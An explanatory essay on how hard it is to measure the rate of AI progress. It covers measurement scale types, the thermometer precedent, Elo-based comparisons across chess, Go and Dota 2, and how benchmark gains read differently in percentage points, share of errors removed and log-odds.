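# How to measure the rate of AI progress when gains in different fields are hard to compare

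## What it takes to measure a rate of progress

The rate of AI progress is how much AI systems improve in a given time. Forecasters use it to estimate when machines will match people at some kind of work, and governments and companies use it to judge how long they have to prepare. Researchers have many results to work with, from games won to exam questions answered, but the results come in different units, and no accepted rule converts one into another.

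In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. In April 2019 OpenAI Five, a system from OpenAI, beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2, a team video game. To calculate the rate of AI progress between these wins, we would subtract AI's capability in 2016 from its capability in 2019 and divide by the roughly three years between them. Capability here means how well a system can do some kind of task. Nobody has a number for it in either year, and the wins don't provide one because each is a milestone, a single yes-or-no event.

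In *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, Eckersley and Nasser (2017) had the same problem on a larger scale when they collected results from across the field for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Text prediction was measured in bits per character and translation by a score based on professional human translations, and their notebook needed a separate file to define its unit systems. The closest thing to a common measure was a set of labels for how a task compared with human performance, a standard they called "very arbitrary".

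### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

In 1946 the psychophysicist S. S. Stevens classified measurement scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes his scheme, and three of his scale types matter here.

Celsius is an interval scale, which means that equal differences on it represent equal changes in temperature. The rise from 10°C to 20°C is half the rise from 20°C to 40°C, and it is still half in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 18° (from 50° to 68°) and 36° (from 68° to 104°). But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because 0°C is the freezing point of water rather than the lowest possible temperature.

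A race time is on a ratio scale, which has equal intervals and a true zero, so twenty seconds is twice as long as ten seconds in any unit of time.

An exam mark is on a ratio scale too if it only counts correct answers, since six right is 50% more than four right. But as a measure of mathematical ability, the mark gives little more than a ranking, because the examiner could have chosen mostly easy questions or mostly hard ones. Stevens put raw scores on the ordinal scale, alongside street numbers and the hardness of minerals, in the table that *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces.

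| Scale | Example | Changes that lose no information | What it lets one claim about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Exam mark, as a measure of ability | Any increasing function | This year's system is better than last year's |
| Interval | Degrees Celsius | Multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant | This year's gain is larger than last year's |
| Ratio | Race time in seconds | Multiplying by a positive number | This year's system is twice as good as last year's |

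A rate needs at least the second row. Talk of exponential progress, which means multiplying by the same factor every year, needs the third.

### Why order cannot settle acceleration

Suppose four AI systems come out a year apart, each better than the one before, and three people score them. The first person gives them scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The second squares those scores, and the third takes their natural logarithms.

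| Scale | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Yearly gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scorer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Squares | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 3, 5, 7 |
| Logarithms | 0 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 1.39 | 0.69, 0.41, 0.29 |

All three scorers rank the systems identically, but progress is steady by the first scorer's numbers, speeds up by the second's and slows down by the third's. If the evidence establishes only the ranking, all three sets of scores are equally justified, and the question of whether AI is accelerating has no answer without a reason to prefer one scorer's gains.

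The same thing happens with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Suppose the frontier, meaning the best systems available at a given date, scores 50%, then 73%, then 88% in three successive years. The gains in percentage points are 23 and 15, so progress has slowed. But if each score is converted to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, the three scores become roughly 0, 1 and 2, and progress is steady. Log-odds are well established (Elo ratings, which measure playing strength in chess, rest on the same conversion), but that alone doesn't make them the right units for skill at mathematics or programming.

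Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, begins with two charts often used to summarise AI progress as a whole. The first shows the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score estimated from many benchmarks, which rises in roughly a straight line. The second shows time horizons, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate, which rise exponentially. Readers would expect steady improvement from the first chart and explosive improvement from the second. Lewis argues that the charts are essentially the same picture with the vertical axis stretched differently, and that neither axis is capability itself.

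People can often rank the gaps between things as well as the things themselves, which gives more information than an order but less than a scale with equal intervals. Lewis gives the example of democracy. One can be confident that the United States is further from North Korea than Iceland is from the United States, even without a unit of democracy. If systems are spaced evenly in time, ranking the gaps between them is enough to detect acceleration, because one only has to judge that the later gap is larger. But many gaps are hard to rank. Lewis doubts that people can compare even some large steps, such as China to Turkey and Turkey to Norway, or the many small gaps among European democracies. Disputes about whether AI sped up in a particular year are mostly about gaps that are similarly hard to rank.

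### From score to skill, and from skill to what matters

Researchers could use a benchmark score as the scale, and its rate of change would then be well defined, but that rate would describe only the score. According to Lewis, drawing a useful conclusion from a score takes two steps, first from the score to the skill the test is meant to measure, and then from that skill to whatever one cares about.

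Sometimes both steps are justified. A person who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, because the time measures running speed directly and "fast" more or less means running speed over a short distance. In football, the first step holds because a stopwatch measures a player's running speed very well, but the second fails because being good at football is not proportional to running speed. For ball control, even the first step is doubtful. One can invent a test, but ten extra points at the bottom of it may not reflect as much extra control as ten at the top.

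Rankings can survive loose links. If a higher score tends to go with more skill, and more skill with more of what one wants, then the higher scorer is probably the better bet, and a weaker link only makes the "probably" weaker. Rates have no such tolerance. Write *c* for capability and *s* for the score, and suppose that *s* = *f*(*c*), where *f* is some increasing function that nobody knows. Then

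- the speed of the score is *f*′(*c*) × *c*′, the slope of *f* times the true speed;
- the acceleration of the score is *f*″(*c*) × (*c*′)² + *f*′(*c*) × *c*″, which contains the true acceleration *c*″ and also a term for the bend in *f*.

Even if the true acceleration is zero, the score speeds up wherever *f* bends upward and slows down wherever it bends downward. Measuring the acceleration of AI from a benchmark would therefore require knowing the shape of *f*, and knowing it again for the second step.

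*AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the typical benchmark as a "grab-bag" of tasks whose selection stretches some regions of ability and squeezes others. Its example is FrontierMath, which it describes as a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A model that gains 20 percentage points there has solved 60 more problems. It may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have picked up one trick that solves 60 similar problems. The score is the same in both cases, so one has to look at the problems themselves to tell which happened. Even the ranking of models can be unclear. The post suggests that around December 2025 one of two Gemini 3 models from Google was solving more of the ordinary problems and the other more of the hardest tier, which leaves it open which of them is better at mathematics.

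The second step can be just as nonlinear. An autopilot that gives correct control inputs 99% of the time is useless, and nearly all of its value may lie in the last fraction of a percent. A system that makes scientific breakthroughs would be transformative at a success rate of a few percent, and later improvements would matter much less. Lewis uses these examples to argue that a small gain in score could mean a very large gain in capability or almost none. Converting scores to log-odds doesn't solve the problem. A pupil who gets six questions out of ten right has odds of 3 to 2, and one who gets four right has odds of 2 to 3, so the first pupil's odds are 9/4 times the second's. That ratio may accurately describe how they answer questions of this kind, but it doesn't mean the first pupil is 9/4 times as good at mathematics.

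Statisticians can reply that people routinely average and regress scores of doubtful scale type and get sensible answers. *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (Velleman and Wilkinson, 1993) complained that users of Stevens's categories were ignoring decades of developments in data analysis. Lewis accepts the practice and explains that it works because common methods tolerate a fair amount of distortion in the scale, and because the conclusion is usually only about order, such as that one group scored higher than another. He also grants that some scales are plainly worse than others. Nobody thinks that capability grows in proportion to the Epoch index raised to the 250th power, so the evidence does narrow the choice of scale a little. It helps less with rates, because conclusions about rates depend on the size of the gaps between scores, and a moderate distortion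 that would barely affect a regression can turn a steady trend into an accelerating one.

### Dropping the single scale

Lewis takes seriously the idea that we should stop asking how fast "AI capability" is rising. Perhaps the phrase names a vague bundle of abilities, and all that exists are the various measures and the distorted relations between them, with none truer than the rest. He doesn't fully accept this view, because some definitions are clearly bad. It would be wrong to define musicianship as the speed at which a person can play the notes, which suggests that musicianship is something real that a definition can get wrong. He recommends replacing the general question with specific ones and arguing each in its own terms. For instance, the question of whether AI is a serious cybersecurity risk relates to recorded incidents, insurance premiums and tests of hacking skill, which are all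 murky but at least partly concrete.

*AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* gives similar advice, which is to track milestones and compare sample outputs from old and new models side by side, but it is less strict about measures in natural units, including time horizons. Lewis is stricter. Natural units help a lot with the first step, since a minute is an excellent unit of time, but they don't help with the second, since a system that handles tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as capable. He seems right, although someone who cares about task length for its own sake doesn't need the second step.

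### The precedent of the thermometer

The opposite response is to hope that a proper scale will come, as it did for heat. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained, in a passage quoted in NYU's *Inventing Temperature* lecture notes on the book of that name by the philosopher Hasok Chang, that each maker of thermometers kept his own standards "without any agreement or reference to one another". Fixed points helped, above all the freezing and boiling of water. Between those points the instruments still disagreed, as the figures that the NYU notes take from Chang show:

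| Thermometer | Readings (°C) | Successive rises |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 | 25, 25, 25, 25 |
| Alcohol | 0, 22, 44, 70, 100 | 22, 22, 26, 30 |
| Water | 0, 5, 26, 57, 100 | 5, 21, 31, 43 |

A bath that warms at a steady rate according to a mercury thermometer warms at an increasing rate according to a water thermometer. The two thermometers rank baths in the same order but differ on whether the warming is accelerating, as the three scorers did. No one could check which liquid was right, because inferring temperature from a liquid's volume requires knowing the law that connects them, and testing that law requires already knowing the temperature. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. The unknown function *f* poses the same problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the physicist Ernst Mach concluded that there was no fact about which fluid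 expanded most evenly until people chose one as the standard.

Physicists got much further than that. In 1772 Jean-André De Luc mixed hot and cold water in known proportions, calculated the temperature each mixture should have, and compared thermometer readings with the result. When the calculated temperature was 40 degrees on his scale, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol thermometer 33.7 and the water thermometer 19.2. His method assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature, which John Dalton disputed in 1808.

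In his 1847 results, Henri Victor Regnault avoided such theories of heat and required only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test. At 350 degrees by the air thermometer, two made of different glass read 360.5 and 354. Air thermometers filled at different densities agreed to within about 0.3 degrees. Supporting theory came later. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* points to ideal-gas theory, which relates the behaviour of a gas linearly to absolute temperature. Chang calls this pattern epistemic iteration, which The HPS Podcast describes as starting from an imperfect position and using the results of inquiry to correct it.

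Lewis sees some reason to hope that the measurement of AI could develop the same way. AI systems don't tire, experimenters can reset them and run them again, and the error of language models in predicting text falls fairly regularly with scale. But he expects AI to be harder to measure than temperature. In his view, the liquids used in thermometers expand almost in proportion to temperature, whereas one measure of AI may rise linearly and another exponentially. His description of the liquids is roughly true of mercury and alcohol, but much less so of water. AI also has very little that could serve as a fixed point. Water froze at the same temperature whichever thermometer was used, but benchmark designers choose questions that separate current models, so the instrument changes along with the thing it measures.

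## Game results: chess, Go and Dota 2

Measuring skill at a game doesn't require a set of test questions, because the opponent supplies the difficulty. Chess players long ago built a rating scale using only wins, draws and losses, and AI researchers now rate programs the same way. The scale works well within a single game. Comparing a gain at chess with a gain at Go or Dota 2 requires a way to convert between the games, and the three obvious methods either give conflicting results or lack data.

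### What an Elo rating measures

The Bradley–Terry model is a standard way to turn the results of paired contests into scores. It gives each player a positive strength. If two players have strengths *a* and *b*, the first wins with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*), so the odds are *a* to *b*. Odds therefore multiply along a chain of players. If Anna has odds of 3 to 1 against Ben, and Ben has odds of 3 to 1 against Carla, the model predicts that Anna has odds of 9 to 1 against Carla and will win 90% of their games. Games between Anna and Carla can show this prediction to be wrong.

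Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised the version that chess players use. It takes logarithms, so that ratings add where strengths multiply:

rating gap = 400 × log₁₀(odds of winning)

A gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a gap of 200 means odds of about 3 to 1. A player who wins 60% of games has odds of 1.5 to 1 and leads by 400 × log₁₀ 1.5, or about 70 points. A draw counts as half a win. (Item response theory, a close relative of this model, has questions in place of opponents.)

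A given gap between two Elo ratings predicts the same odds of winning anywhere on the scale, so Elo is an interval scale for predicting who beats whom. It isn't a ratio scale, because adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave all the predictions unchanged.

### A unit that belongs to the contest

Suppose the player who wins 60% of single games now plays best-of-five matches against the same opponent. The chance of winning a match is 0.216 (0.6³) in three games, 0.259 in four and 0.207 in five. The total is about 68%, or odds of 2.15 to 1, which corresponds to a lead of about 133 Elo points. This is nearly double the lead from single games, although neither player has improved.

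Ratings based on single games and ratings based on matches can disagree about whether progress is accelerating, because matches stretch some rating gaps by a larger factor than others. Suppose a program starts level with a fixed opponent and, judged by single games, gains 382 points on it in each of two years. It would win 90% of games after the first year and almost 99% after the second. Judged by best-of-five matches, it would gain about 826 points in the first year and 1,074 in the second. Both ratings are correct, but only the match rating shows the program's progress accelerating.

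Real contests also differ in speed and length. When AlphaGo played the European Go champion Fan Hui in 2015, it won all five formal games, but Hui won two of five informal games with less time per move, according to Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress*. Ten games are too few to estimate the gap between the players, but there is no reason to expect the same gap at both speeds. A chess game lasts about 80 moves and a Go game about 150, while OpenAI Five made about 20,000 choices in a game of Dota 2, by its developers' count (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). A longer game can work a little like a longer match, because a small advantage has more chances to affect the result. A hundred Elo points in chess therefore aren't equivalent to a hundred in Go, and the Elo formula doesn't provide a conversion.

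### Chess: a steady climb

The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by playing them against one another on standard hardware at tournament speed. *Historic trends in chess AI*, by the research group AI Impacts, compares the top rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018 with a straight-line trend. The group found no jump equal to ten or more years of earlier progress. The largest jump, in 2008, was equal to four years of progress.

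Even that jump was partly an artefact of a hardware change. The association moved some programs to a faster computer at the same time as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Other rating lists, which didn't change hardware, recorded a jump roughly 120 points smaller. The average program on the Swedish list gained about the same amount at the time.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collects 31 ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. The ratings rose by an average of 37.6 Elo points a year, starting from novice level. By July 2021 the best program, Stockfish 13, was rated 3547, which is 665 points above the human record (Magnus Carlsen's 2882, in May 2014). Taken literally, that gap means odds of about 46 to 1 in Stockfish's favor. But modern engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines, and Carlsen earned his against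 people, so the accuracy of that figure depends on the games that link the two groups.

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. The match is the most famous event in the history of computer chess, but it is hard to find in these trends. Deep Blue ran on purpose-built hardware that examined 200 million positions a second, so we can learn little from it about programs on ordinary machines, which kept improving at their usual pace.

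Thompson and colleagues attribute most of the climb in ratings to computing power. In their data, a tenfold increase in computing power is associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, and differences in computing power account for 88% of the variation in ratings. (Deep Blue's designers had planned on 200 points for a tenfold increase in speed.) The 88% figure probably overstates the role of hardware, because chess algorithms also improved over those six decades, and a regression on computing power alone attributes the effects of any simultaneous improvements to computing power. The same paper cites a study in which a modern chess program running on a 1994 desktop computer would have matched Kasparov, years before Deep Blue did so with far more hardware.

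### Go before and after AlphaGo

Go programs also improved, but from a low base. A better search method introduced in 2006 brought them to advanced amateur level on a small board. Thompson and colleagues calculate an average gain of 84 Elo points a year from the 1970s onwards, compared with 37.6 in chess. Elo points in Go and chess are different units, so these figures don't show that AI progressed more than twice as fast at Go. The Go ratings are also less direct, because Thompson and colleagues inferred each program's rank from its opponents and the handicap stones it received, then converted ranks to Elo with a European Go Federation formula.

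AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui was the first by a program over a professional Go player on the full-sized board without a handicap. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described this as a feat that people had thought was at least a decade away, and reported that AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other programs. This win rate fits the ratings in *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), which puts the earlier program CrazyStone slightly below 2000 and AlphaGo on a single machine just short of 3000. A gap of 1,000 points predicts a win rate of 99.7%.

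Writing on the eve of the match with Lee Sedol, Brundage concluded that the gain from better methods, measured on equal hardware, was probably real but much smaller than those 1,000 points. DeepMind had tested AlphaGo on many hardware configurations, and its rating ranged from about 2200 to well over 3000 depending on the machine. The version near 3000 used 48 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 8 graphics processors (GPUs). With a single GPU, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than CrazyStone and Zen, another leading program, and perhaps no stronger than the newest version of Zen. The largest configuration used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, whereas Brundage found no earlier Go program that ran on more than about 36 CPUs, and only one that definitely used GPUs.

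This argument is persuasive up to a point, but running AlphaGo on one GPU is a harsh test of its method, because neural networks depend on GPUs and CrazyStone didn't use any. Brundage himself notes that AlphaGo beat all existing programs even with its search switched off, which is hard to explain by hardware alone. And if part of the advance was a method that could make good use of more hardware, the gain can't be cleanly divided between method and hardware.

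Later programs show the same dependence. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that a network from KataGo, an open-source Go program, plays like a weak professional when it doesn't search ahead, with a rating of about 2738. Eight steps of search per move raise this to about 3063, and 512 steps raise it to 4500, over 600 points above the best human. Because the same network's rating can vary by 1,762 points with the amount of search, a Go rating is incomplete without the computing budget used.

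DeepMind kept improving AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 and the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) reports that after 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero played far better than the version that beat Lee, which had taken months to train.

### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy a building in the other's base. Each player controls one hero, and a team can see only the parts of the map near its own units. OpenAI's first bot beat a leading professional in 2017 in a restricted one-against-one version. In 2018, OpenAI Five beat a team of strong semi-professionals in the full five-against-five format and then lost to professionals. On 13 April 2019, it beat OG, the world champions, two games to none.

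OpenAI Five learned by playing against itself. Berner and colleagues estimate that its training took 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days of computation (one petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day). They measured its progress with TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo. A rating of 0 corresponds to random play, and a player rated about 8.3 points above an opponent wins 80% of their games.

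After the match they trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch under the final rules. It needed only 150 petaflop/s-days to reach a level at which it won over 98% of games against OpenAI Five. Its ratings rose as follows:

| Day of training | TrueSkill | Average gain per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – |
| 13 | 210 | 16.2 |
| 20 | 232 | 3.1 |
| 33 | 245 | 1.0 |
| 42 | 258 | 1.4 |

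On this scale, progress almost stopped after two weeks. Berner and colleagues suspect that the scale partly explains the early rise, because learning to beat bad players consistently is easy, and an 80% win rate over any opponent is worth the same 8.3 points. The rating means little outside Dota 2, even when converted to Elo. Winning 80% of games is worth 241 Elo points, so 258 TrueSkill points would be nearly 7,500. That is more than twice Stockfish's rating, but it doesn't mean that Rerun is twice as good at Dota 2 as Stockfish is at chess, because the two scales have different zeros and different units.

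Another problem with OpenAI Five's curve is that the game kept changing during the ten months of training. Dota 2's publisher released new versions, and OpenAI gave the system control of more actions. Berner and colleagues rated all earlier versions of the system under the final rules, which put the older ones at a disadvantage. They think this helps explain why the curve bends at around 600 petaflop/s-days, where a major game update coincided with the addition of a new action.

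### Unequal terms

The three famous matches kept different things equal between the human and the machine.

| Match | Much the same for both sides | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue and Kasparov, 1997 | Rules, tournament time limits, full view of the board | Stored openings and endgames, preparation aimed at Kasparov, computing power, fatigue |
| AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, 2016 | Rules, full view of the board | Training on a large database of games, computing power, fatigue |
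| OpenAI Five and OG, 2019 | Team size, version of the game, average reaction time | Game state supplied as data rather than a screen, hand-written rules for buying items |

OpenAI Five and OG played a reduced version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without the items that let a player control several units. OpenAI Five had trained on this version, while OG's professional players had built their skill on the full game.

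*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) lists seven ways a match between a human and a machine can be uneven: what each side perceives, what actions it can take and how fast, how much it has practised, what recorded knowledge it can consult, how much computing power it has, how much emotion and tiredness affect it, and how much common sense it has. In board games, the unevenness is mostly in knowledge, computing power and emotion. Video games add differences in perception and action. OpenAI Five reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, close to the typical human time of 250 milliseconds, but it received the health and position of every visible unit at once, while a person has to click on them one by one.

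Small changes in the terms of a match may greatly affect the result. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professional StarCraft II players in private matches when it could see the whole map, apart from areas hidden from its side. After DeepMind made it move a camera as humans do, it lost a live match to one of the same players. One game isn't enough to show that the camera caused the loss, but the two results don't measure the same thing.

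Canaan and colleagues conclude that only a system equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human could compete on completely fair terms. They add that game results are still worth having, and that a machine's unfair advantages may be desirable in practical applications. They also notice a double standard in how people praise a human for knowing more openings or calculating further ahead but call the same advantages unfair in a machine.

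The terms of the matches differ from game to game, and in Dota 2 they changed from match to match, which makes the rate of progress hard to measure. If the terms were equally unfair every time, they would do little harm, just as a thermometer that always reads three degrees too high still shows correctly how much a room has warmed.

### Lists of milestones

One way to measure progress without ratings is to list the dates on which machines reached human level and see whether they get closer together. The histories in Canaan and colleagues' paper include such dates. TD-Gammon came within a point of a former world champion over 40 games of backgammon in 1992, and the landmark years for chess, Go, StarCraft and Dota 2 are 1997, 2016, 2018 and 2019. The gaps are 5, 19, 2 and 1 years, which looks like a long pause followed by acceleration.

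The pattern depends on who made the list and what researchers chose to work on. Brundage dates roughly human-level play on Atari games to 2014 or 2015, and including it makes the pause after chess a little shorter and adds another short gap. Researchers also became more interested in video games because AI had mastered Go and they wanted a harder target, so some of the bunching reflects a change of attention. The dates also depend on effort. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people, while one or two people at Facebook were working on a rival program. Each date marks when a team with enough money and staff succeeded, which may be years after the task first became feasible.

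### Three exchange rates between games

A better exchange rate would use the size of each advance as well as its date. Three candidates give these figures:

| | Chess | Go | Dota 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of earlier progress gained at once | Never ten or more, 1984–2018 | About 12, or two to three on modest hardware | No earlier trend |
| Time to cross the human range | About 40 years | Over 30 years | At most six years |
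| Computing power | 242 Elo points per tenfold increase | 246 Elo points per tenfold increase | 770 petaflop/s-days to train; no comparable series |

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a jump by how many years early it came, given the earlier rate of progress. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Jumps of ten years or more count as substantial. AI Impacts looked for substantial jumps in 38 trends, from bridge spans to explosives, and found them in 20, though it had picked trends that seemed likely to have them.

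Measuring gains in years ahead of trend avoids only part of the problem of comparing different scales. Stretching the axis and the trend together doesn't change the date when the old trend would have reached a new level. But one has to extend the trend beyond the data to find that date, and a line that is straight on one axis curves on another, so the result depends on the shape one assumes for the trend. For example, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest sailing ships and their successors jumped more than ten years ahead of trend eleven times if the trend is linear or exponential, and never if it is hyperbolic.

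AI Impacts' case studies include chess but neither Go nor Dota 2. For Go, a rough calculation puts AlphaGo's lead of about 1,000 points over CrazyStone at 12 years of progress, at the average rate of 84 points a year. The single-GPU version's lead of about 200 points equals between two and three years, well below the threshold. Both figures mix ratings from different sources, and the average of 84 includes AlphaGo's own results. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in Go programs and predicted superhuman play within four years, which Brundage counts as one year off. Compared with that forecast, there was hardly any jump. The same calculation isn't possible for Dota 2 because there is no earlier series of ratings from which to take a rate.

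**Time to cross the human range.** Another measure is how long AI took to get from beginner to champion. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that this took more than 30 years, from some time before 1987 to 2017. She didn't treat AlphaGo's win over Ke Jie as proof of superiority, so she used a version from October 2017 that won 89 of 100 games against the one he had faced. If the earlier version would have beaten him in more than 11% of games, the later one should beat him more than half the time, since odds multiply.

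*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives a crossing time of about 21 years, from the game's release in 1998 to AlphaStar's wins in December 2018. Korzekwa warns that the end point depends on whether the AI may give commands faster than people can. The starting point is also uncertain because it rests on private conversations with people who write StarCraft bots. Thompson and colleagues' history of computer chess implies a crossing time of about 40 years, from a program of novice strength in 1957 to Deep Blue.

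Dota 2 came out in 2013, so AI can't have taken more than six years to cross the human range. OpenAI Five went from random play to beating the champions in under ten months, and Rerun reached a higher level in about two months. AI progress at Dota 2 looks at least five times as fast as at Go mostly because Dota 2 came out later. Deep learning and large GPU clusters were available within a few years of its release, while Go programmers had to wait decades for them. If Dota 2 had existed since 1968, when the first Go program appeared, crossing the human range might have taken half a century.

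The width of the human range may also vary between games. Brundage inferred from AlphaGo's hardware tests that human skill covers a fairly small part of the possible range, since extra processors alone took the program from amateur to professional strength. This is consistent with Grace's figure of 30 years, because even a narrow range can take a long time to cross if progress is slow.

**Computing power.** In Thompson and colleagues' paper, a tenfold increase in computing power goes with a gain of 242 Elo points in chess and 246 in Go. These similar figures don't establish a law that holds across games, because an Elo point is not the same unit in chess as in Go. Rating chess by best-of-five matches, for example, would roughly double its figure without changing Go's. The fit is also much looser in Go, where computing power accounts for 49% of the variation, compared with 88% in chess.

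Dota 2 can't be included in the comparison because its figure of 770 petaflop/s-days measures computation used in training, while Thompson and colleagues counted what programs used while playing. OpenAI Five doesn't search through future positions when it plays. Berner and colleagues report using a model 20 times larger than AlphaGo's, batches of data 50 to 150 times larger and 25 times as much training time, but they don't give AlphaGo's total in petaflop/s-days. Their own total of 770 leaves out the machines that played the practice games and covers about 30% of the cost of the run.

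The computation needed to reach a given level of play is also hard to define. Rerun became a stronger player than OpenAI Five with a fifth of the computation, so OpenAI Five's figure is the amount the first success happened to use, including many changes of plan, rather than the amount the game required. Computation doesn't yet offer a way to convert between progress in Go and progress in Dota 2, though whether it can serve as a unit for AI progress in general is a wider question.

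### Where ratings fail inside a game

Ratings can mislead even within a single game. Chess is probably a draw with perfect play, although no one has proved it. Suppose one engine wins 10 games out of 100 against another and draws the rest. Its score is 55%, and it leads by about 35 rating points. Now suppose both engines improve until the better one wins only 2 games in 100 and draws the rest. Its lead shrinks to 7 points, though it still never loses. As engines approach perfect play, their ratings bunch together because more of their games end in draws. Testers could get more wins by starting from lopsided positions, but that would be a different contest, and its rating points wouldn't be comparable with those from standard games.

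It is also hard to tell from a high rating how a player wins. A machine and a human might be equally good, except that the human makes a losing blunder in three games out of ten and the machine never does. If they split the other seven, the machine scores 65% and leads by about 108 rating points, with no better ideas than the human. *Thoughts on Esport AIs*, a 2018 blog post, suggested something similar about OpenAI Five, arguing that precise timing and a few dozen well-learned patterns might be enough to beat professionals without any ability to plan. The post predicted that if OpenAI released the system to the public, someone would find a strange strategy that beat it.

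OpenAI opened its Dota 2 system to the public for four days in April 2019. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, including 3,140 that the humans abandoned. Without those games, its lead over the public falls from roughly 890 Elo points to 790. Twenty-nine teams beat it at least once, and one team won ten games in a row, according to Canaan and colleagues. The Go program KataGo has a similar weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that strategies built specifically to exploit such programs can defeat it.

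The Bradley–Terry model can't represent results like these, because it gives each player a single strength. Based on those ten games, it would rate the team above OpenAI Five. Since OpenAI Five had just beaten OG, the world champions, the model would then favour the team against OG.

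## Benchmark scores near the floor and the ceiling

A benchmark's questions stay the same as models improve, so once a model answers nearly all of them, further improvement hardly shows in its score. Improvement is also hidden while even the easiest questions are too hard for the model. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is an example of both. In data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, it scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of problems in the style of an American high-school competition. A somewhat better model could have gained at most 8 points on GSM8K, and might have gained only one or two on Mock AIME.

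### Three readings of one gain

Suppose a model's score rises from 90% to 95%. It has gained five percentage points. It has also lost half its errors, since its error rate has fallen from 10% to 5%. In log-odds it has gained 0.75, because its odds of success have risen from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1. Other gains look quite different on the three readings:

| Rise in score | Percentage points | Share of errors removed | Gain in log-odds |
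|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 1 | 1% | 0.70 |
| 50% to 60% | 10 | 20% | 0.41 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 98% to 99% | 1 | 50% | 0.70 |

A rise in benchmark score from 50% to 60% is larger in percentage points than a rise from 1% to 2% or from 98% to 99%, but smaller in log-odds. The latter two rises are equal in log-odds, although going from 1% to 2% removes almost no errors.

How to read a gain depends on the job. Percentage points suit work where each success is worth the same and failures do little harm. If a company receives 1,000 routine enquiries a day and its staff handle those the AI can't, a gain of ten percentage points saves the staff 100 enquiries a day, whatever the starting score.

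For an autopilot, the share of errors removed is more informative than the gain in percentage points. Raising its success rate from 99.9% to 99.99% adds only 0.09 points but makes failures ten times rarer. The same applies to long tasks in which every step has to work. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time, while one with 99.9% accuracy per step completes it about 90% of the time.

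If a research system solves 2% of the open problems it attempts instead of 1%, it produces twice as many discoveries, so it is natural to compare the two scores by their ratio. This assumes that the system's answers are easy to check. Otherwise a mathematician has to find the two correct proofs in every 100, and the system may not be worth using.

Log-odds treat the two ends of the scale alike, which makes them a reasonable default when nobody has a particular use in mind. Here is how they compare with points for four OpenAI models on Mock AIME, from the same Epoch data, with o1 and GPT-5 both at medium reasoning effort:

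| Model | Release | Score | Log-odds | Points per month since previous row | Log-odds per month since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1% | −4.6 | – | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 7% | −2.6 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 73% | 1.0 | 8.0 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 87% | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.12 |

Measured in either points or log-odds, progress sped up before o1 and slowed down after it. But the middle period was about 17 times as fast as the one before it in points, and less than three times as fast in log-odds. Much of the apparent speedup in points comes from the score starting near the floor.

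Log-odds exaggerate small differences between scores near the ends of the scale. GPT-4's score of 1% is rounded, so its true score could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%, which gives log-odds from −5.3 to −4.2. The gain in log-odds from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo could therefore be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.7.

### Guessing and broken questions

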